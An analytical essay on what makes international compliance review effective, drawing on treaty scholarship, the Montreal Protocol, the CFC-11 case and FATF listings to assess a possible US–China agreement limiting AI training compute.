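The Board of Trade, a standing body that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, began operating during the September summit, according to the White House. It held its first formal meeting by video link on 13 November. Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* (2026), which uses the Chinese name for the board, reports that officials discussed tariffs, farm trade and "other issues of mutual concern". China's Commerce Ministry did not announce any decisions.

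The board's main task is to plan how each country will cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. The American list includes microwave ovens, toys and Christmas decorations, and the Chinese list is mostly farm products, according to UA.News' *US and China hold first Trade Council meeting*. Both governments chose goods they consider non-sensitive, and no AI chips are among those named in public accounts. The American participants came from the Trade Representative's office and the Treasury. UA.News does not mention the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports.

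The two governments already disagree about who should act first. Beijing wants Washington to carry out the tariff cuts before China buys more American farm goods. Despite China's pledge of $17 billion a year, its purchases of these goods, excluding soybeans, were heading for a seven-year low in 2026, according to a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that a working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss market access and product rules. As with Phase One, the board can compare purchases with the pledge, but neither government has announced what happens if purchases fall short.

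George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could help build trust and might eventually make it possible to discuss harder subjects (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The phrase "other issues of mutual concern" is broad enough for Chinese officials to raise chip controls, but the Americans would first have to drop their refusal to discuss them. Bessent, Greer and He held a video call the week before the board met. Bessent and He also lead the AI dialogue, so a dispute over chips is more likely to come up in their calls than on the board's agenda.

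## What makes review change what governments do?

A review can be timely and accurate without changing what a government does. The monthly figures on China's Phase One purchases, for example, led to no penalty. Scholars have disagreed for more than three decades about when review is effective. Some see it mainly as help for governments that intend to keep their promises, while others think it has little effect unless a government that cheats expects to be punished.

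### Failures without bad faith

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out what critics later called the managerial account. They assume that states generally try to comply with treaties, but admit that nobody can prove this. Anyone testing this statistically would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

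Chayes and Chayes give practical reasons for this assumption. A state doesn't have to sign a treaty that goes against its interests. Once it has signed, officials tend to follow the rule because reconsidering every decision takes time, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the government seriously questioned whether to honour an inconvenient commitment.

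"On Compliance," by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, traces most failures to comply with treaties to ambiguity, lack of capacity and delay. World trade rules banned import quotas but didn't clearly cover voluntary limits by exporters, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers "volunteer" to sell less in the United States. Capacity becomes a problem when a government has to control other people's behaviour. It can stop its own nuclear tests with an order, but to cut air pollution it needs laws, inspectors and the cooperation of power companies. Delay is normal whenever a treaty requires large economic changes.

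On this account, a review body should clarify the rules, help states that lack staff or money, and allow time for change. Penalties are expensive and hard to organise, and they can start a chain of retaliation. The parties need only an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. Chayes and Chayes point out that the United States did not leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain.

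### Promises that cost little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but doubt that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They compare states to school orchestras that make few mistakes despite losing most of their rehearsals, perhaps because they chose easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that require little of them.

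Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. Each benefits when both cut their tariffs, but either could gain more for a while by secretly or openly raising its own. In simplified form, a penalty deters cheating if:

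G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

G is the one-period gain from cheating, L is the loss in each period of punishment, and T is the number of punishment periods. The discount factor δ, 0.95 in the example, is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

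The sum in brackets cannot exceed 19 at that discount factor. If a rival has only a 40% chance of noticing a one-time breach, the expected penalty is worth at most 7.6 times L. Better monitoring raises the chance of detection, and stronger penalties raise L. Deterrence requires some of both, because even certain detection does not deter a government that expects no penalty.

The threat of a penalty can influence governments even if the treaty text does not include it. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, cites the finding by Downs and colleagues that expected punishment helped to sustain some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

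Downs and colleagues doubt that most violations are innocent, and they cite the interwar naval limits as evidence. They report that the Japanese cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, which is hard to blame on unclear wording or a lack of skill. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about or suspected. Their example of two American aircraft carriers, which weighed nearly 36,000 tons under a 33,000-ton limit, is weaker. The American navy argued that another clause allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack, so that dispute fits the managerial account better.

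### What the two accounts predict for compute

Chayes and Chayes would probably expect a compute agreement to lead to honest confusion about what counts as one cluster, and to late filings from ministries that lack the necessary laws. A standing body could settle most of these problems by providing shared definitions and helping with paperwork.

For Downs and colleagues, the level of the cap would matter most. Every government would keep to a cap far above any training run its companies had planned, so compliance would not show that the agreement had changed what governments do. MIRI's proposed cap is below current practice and would give governments strong reasons to cheat from the first day.

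A fixed cap on training compute at today's frontier would constrain developers little at first and more each year. If the largest runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's figures imply, developers would want sixteen times the permitted compute after two years. Perfect compliance in the first year would therefore be weak evidence of compliance in the third. Negotiators would have to agree at the start on penalties strong enough to deter violations later, when the temptation would be greater.

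The idea of an acceptable level of compliance also works less well for compute agreements than for many other treaties. The harm from a factory that pollutes too much is roughly proportional to its emissions. But a single illegal training run could produce a dangerous model that others then copy, even if every other developer obeyed the rules.

### Counting treaties that worked

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) brings together quantitative evidence from many fields. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years to find 224 studies of treaties' effects. They examined whether outcomes moved in the direction each treaty intended, then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

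Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, including security and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no similar benefit.

Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, told Nautilus that enforcement means a court, committee or other legal body can impose a specific sanction or consequence. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. Publishing a critical report would not be enough to meet the team's definition.

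These results give Downs and colleagues only tentative support. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, write that enforcement "could" make treaties more effective. The 2022 synthesis also found that successful treaties work through social pressure and shared norms more than through long legal processes, which is closer to the managerial account. Poirier said that agreements among fewer than about five countries seem to do better, but he suggested that this may be because their members already think alike, which makes the finding less encouraging for Washington and Beijing.

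The studies behind the synthesis compare governments that chose their own commitments. Suppose 60 of 100 governments already plan to cut a pollutant, and only those 60 join a treaty requiring the cut. All 60 comply, but the treaty has changed nothing. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing similar countries or following the same country over time, but they can rarely measure what a government privately intended.

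Strong review can also look less effective than it is if states use it mainly for treaties that are harder to obey. For example, if 95% of parties obey an easy treaty without inspections and 70% obey a hard one with inspections, a simple comparison would suggest that inspections did harm, even though they may have raised compliance with the hard treaty from 40%. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement. States evidently do attach stronger enforcement to more demanding agreements, but the correlation doesn't show how much of their behaviour the enforcement caused.

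Poirier says researchers have found an association between the Convention on the Rights of the Child and an increase in child labour. It is hard to see how the treaty would cause that. Child labour may have been getting worse in the countries that joined, or their governments may have kept better records of child labour that already existed.

### What repeated reporting adds

*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) examines one treaty in more detail, the UN Convention against Torture. Governments normally report every four years on how they carry out the treaty. A committee of ten independent experts questions their representatives and publishes recommendations, but it cannot impose fines.

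Using original data on these reports, Creamer and Simmons found that repeated participation in the process was associated with less widespread torture. They think the process has its main effect within the country, where human rights groups write their own accounts to challenge the official report, newspapers cover the hearing, and legislators take up the recommendations. *The Proof Is in the Process* (2019) adds that officials may learn from preparing a report and absorb the norms of the experts who question them, and that the committees' work helps develop the law. Their research on women's rights, summarised in *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, also found policy improvements after self-reporting.

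This does not directly contradict the weak result for transparency provisions in the 2022 synthesis. Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties by their design, while Creamer and Simmons measured how far governments used a reporting system. A transparency provision is unlikely to achieve much if governments don't use it. But governments decide whether to report, and one that is already reducing torture may be more willing to do so. Some of the improvement could therefore have happened without the reporting.

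There are also victims and lawyers inside the country who want to use the committee's findings on torture. For a secret training run, the only comparable group may be the staff who work on it.

### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its 198 parties have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals. It also has one of the most complete review systems of any treaty.

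Three expert panels, covering science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, report at least every four years, and the parties use the reports to decide whether to tighten the limits. The technology panel is particularly useful because it tells governments which replacements are available and what they cost.

The parties can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty through an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification, and no party can opt out. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only governments that ratify it.

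This arrangement let the parties move quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. By 1990 they had agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996. So far they have adopted their adjustments without a vote.

In a compute agreement, officials could similarly lower an existing training threshold by adjustment but would need an amendment to regulate something new, such as running models. The double majority would not help the United States and China, though, because each would have a veto if it were its own voting group.

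Chayes and Chayes note that four years after signing, only about half of the member states had fully met their duty to report CFC consumption. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the skills to collect the data. The parties helped them, and nearly every government now reports each year.

The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its main limits, and a Multilateral Fund has paid them more than $4 billion since 1991 for the added cost of complying. Trade restrictions put pressure on countries outside the treaty. Parties could not buy CFCs from those countries from 1990, or sell CFCs to them from 1993. The economist Scott Barrett credits these restrictions with helping to bring almost every country into the treaty.

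### The Implementation Committee and Russia

An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions, handles cases of non-compliance. Another party, the secretariat or the government concerned can raise a case. That government can explain itself but may not help write or adopt the recommendation on its own case. The meeting of all parties then decides what to do. Its options range from aid and a formal warning to the loss of treaty privileges, including trade.

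In 1995, Russia warned that it could not stop making CFCs by the Montreal Protocol's deadline. The parties adopted restrictions on Russian exports over Russia's objection and linked foreign aid to progress. Russian factories ended production in 2000 with donors' money. The parties could both penalize Russia and offer it money, and Russia was poor and wanted the help. None of these conditions is likely to hold for a state that breaks a compute limit to gain a military advantage.

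*Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* (Foster and Voigt, 2024) describes how similar in-house committees spread to many other treaties. Some newer ones, such as the Paris Agreement's, have no penalties and copy only the part of the Montreal system that governments dislike least.

Critics doubt how much the Montreal Protocol changed at the start. Downs and colleagues cite studies suggesting that its early limits mostly confirmed cuts companies were already willing to make, and most of the reductions came before ratification. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some researchers consider ozone a "benign" problem for Europe, where governments had similar interests. The argument is less convincing for the later deadlines, which went well beyond the original promise, although falling costs probably made them easier to accept. Companies also found substitutes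 for most uses of CFCs, whereas AI developers have no comparable substitute for computing power.

### The CFC-11 surprise

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11, a chemical used in foam insulation, was falling only half as fast as before. The cause appeared to be about 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since the worldwide phase-out in 2010, so somebody was probably making it illegally.

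The Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group, soon found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. A year later, scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. By then Chinese officials were inspecting factories and destroying illegal production lines. Global emissions had returned to about their earlier level by 2019.

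The parties asked their expert panels to investigate, and Chinese officials answered questions at their meetings. There was apparently no formal finding against China, but outside evidence and embarrassment were enough. The Chinese government had little reason to defend small companies that were also breaking Chinese law, but it would have much more reason to defend a secret training project of its own.

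The treaty's official data had missed the violation. Independent scientists could find it because the chemical crossed borders, but they still took about five years to publish the evidence. A training run releases nothing that a neighbouring country can collect and analyse.

### When banks respond to a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries created it in 1989. It has about forty members, and regional partner bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 countries and territories.

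Officials from other governments read a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and interview regulators, police and banks. They grade the country's compliance with the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and, separately, how well its system works in practice. A country with serious weaknesses can go on a public "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan. A few, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a "black list", and the FATF tells its members to take measures against them.

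The FATF cannot fine a country, but banks that read its lists may ask more questions about payments from a grey-listed country or stop dealing with its banks. In a 2019 study in *International Organization*, Julia Morse found that listing made governments more likely to adopt the required laws against terrorist financing, and she attributes much of this to market pressure.

Estimates of the financial cost of grey-listing differ. A 2021 working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covered 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average after a country was listed. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined international bank payments in 2016 and found up to 10% fewer payments into listed countries but no change in payments out. Listed countries often have other problems that also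 frighten investors, such as weak banks or political crises.

The more serious criticism is that governments learn to satisfy the assessors. A law counts if it is in force by the end of the assessors' visit, which encourages countries to pass one just in time. In the FATF's own 2022 review, 76% of countries had adequate laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years earlier, but many were much weaker at using them. Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter argued in 2014 that there was little evidence the evaluations reduced money laundering itself.

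For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested what firms do in practice. They sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted to set up anonymous companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens, which had faced years of outside pressure.

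The United States shows that a powerful country has little to fear from a bad review. In 2016 FATF assessors gave it the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who owns companies. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, and the FATF raised the grade in 2024. The Treasury then exempted American companies from the law in March 2025. The FATF never put the country on its grey list during this time.

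A similar list could influence smaller countries that want foreign money for data centres, because banks might refuse to finance a site in a country that fails to keep a chip register. The American and Chinese governments can raise the money at home, and investors might even reward a company that got ahead by breaking the rules.

### Which conditions matter between two rivals

Individual cases strongly support the view that independent information makes review more effective. The CFC-11 evidence came from outside the official reports, and nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme when they concentrated on what Iraq had declared. Dai contrasts the nuclear treaty, whose organisation conducts its own inspections, with most human rights treaties. The weak result for oversight in the 2022 synthesis suggests that information alone is rarely enough. Two rivals need independent information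 most because neither will trust the other's reports, but each may hesitate to share its intelligence with a joint body.

Moderate evidence, mainly from Creamer and Simmons and the Montreal panels, supports reviewing on a regular timetable. Repeated reviews let reviewers ask what happened to last year's promises, and with a fixed date no government has to justify asking for a meeting. Two rivals can agree on a calendar more easily than on inspections. But either can abandon it, as Russia did when it suspended New START, so a timetable helps more to prevent neglect than to keep reviews going in a crisis.

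The evidence that review works better when no single party can block a decision comes from only a few cases, but they all support it. Russia could not stop the ozone decision of 1995. China reportedly opposed grey-listing Pakistan in 2018 but dropped its objection, and Pakistan then worked through 34 required steps before leaving the list in 2022. Downs and colleagues credit the World Trade Organization (WTO) with a similar improvement. Under the older system, the losing country could block a panel's ruling, whereas WTO members can now stop one only if all of them agree. However, a losing country can still hold up a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody will hear, because the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body until it stopped working in December 2019.

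In an agreement between two rivals, neither can outvote the other. They could still let technical staff publish findings of fact without a vote, as the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels do, and leave the governments to decide whether those findings show a violation. Both sides would then have to respond to the same findings, even if they never agreed on whether there was a violation.

Technical help clearly works where a government is willing but lacks the means, and the early Montreal reports are the best example. A lack of means explains less about compliance in rich countries. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution, the text was clear and governments had enough time, but political capacity did not predict which of them met their targets. Technical help would therefore matter less to the United States and China than to third countries that chips might pass through,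 such as those without trained customs officers.

Graduated consequences have the best statistical support because enforcement stood out in the 2022 synthesis, though the synthesis does not show that gradual penalties work better than severe ones. A small first penalty is easier to use and leaves room to correct a mistake, but the size of a penalty can be decisive. Downs and colleagues describe how oil tankers routinely broke limits on dumping oil until governments required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Detaining a tanker cost its owner about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost perfect.

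Penalties are hardest to arrange between equally powerful countries. The 1987 US semiconductor tariffs worked against Japan, an ally that depended on American military protection. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, suggest that the United States supports enforcement when it will change other countries' behaviour more than its own. China may reason the same way, in which case each country would want a penalty that mainly hurts the other. They might agree on matching penalties, such as a temporary loss of chip imports or of access to foreign data centres. If one country trained a model above the agreed limit, allowing the other to train an equally large one would be easier to carry out, but it would add a second dangerous training run.

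Finally, a finding has more effect if somebody inside the country can use it. The human rights evidence for this is moderate, and there is one encouraging example from the Cold War. When the Reagan administration wanted a looser reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Congress insisted that missile-defence tests follow the traditional one. The Defense Department then checked each test against its own classified rules. This did restrain testing, but it was hard for the Soviet Union to verify because its lawyers had not seen the rules.

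American legislators, courts and journalists could use a report on compute in a similar way. Chinese citizens have much less freedom to challenge their government over a security programme, though a ministry in Beijing could use the findings against a company or a provincial government. Both uses require the two governments to share some findings outside the private meeting. They could keep inspectors' evidence secret and publish a short yearly statement of which declarations were late, which questions remained unanswered and for how long.
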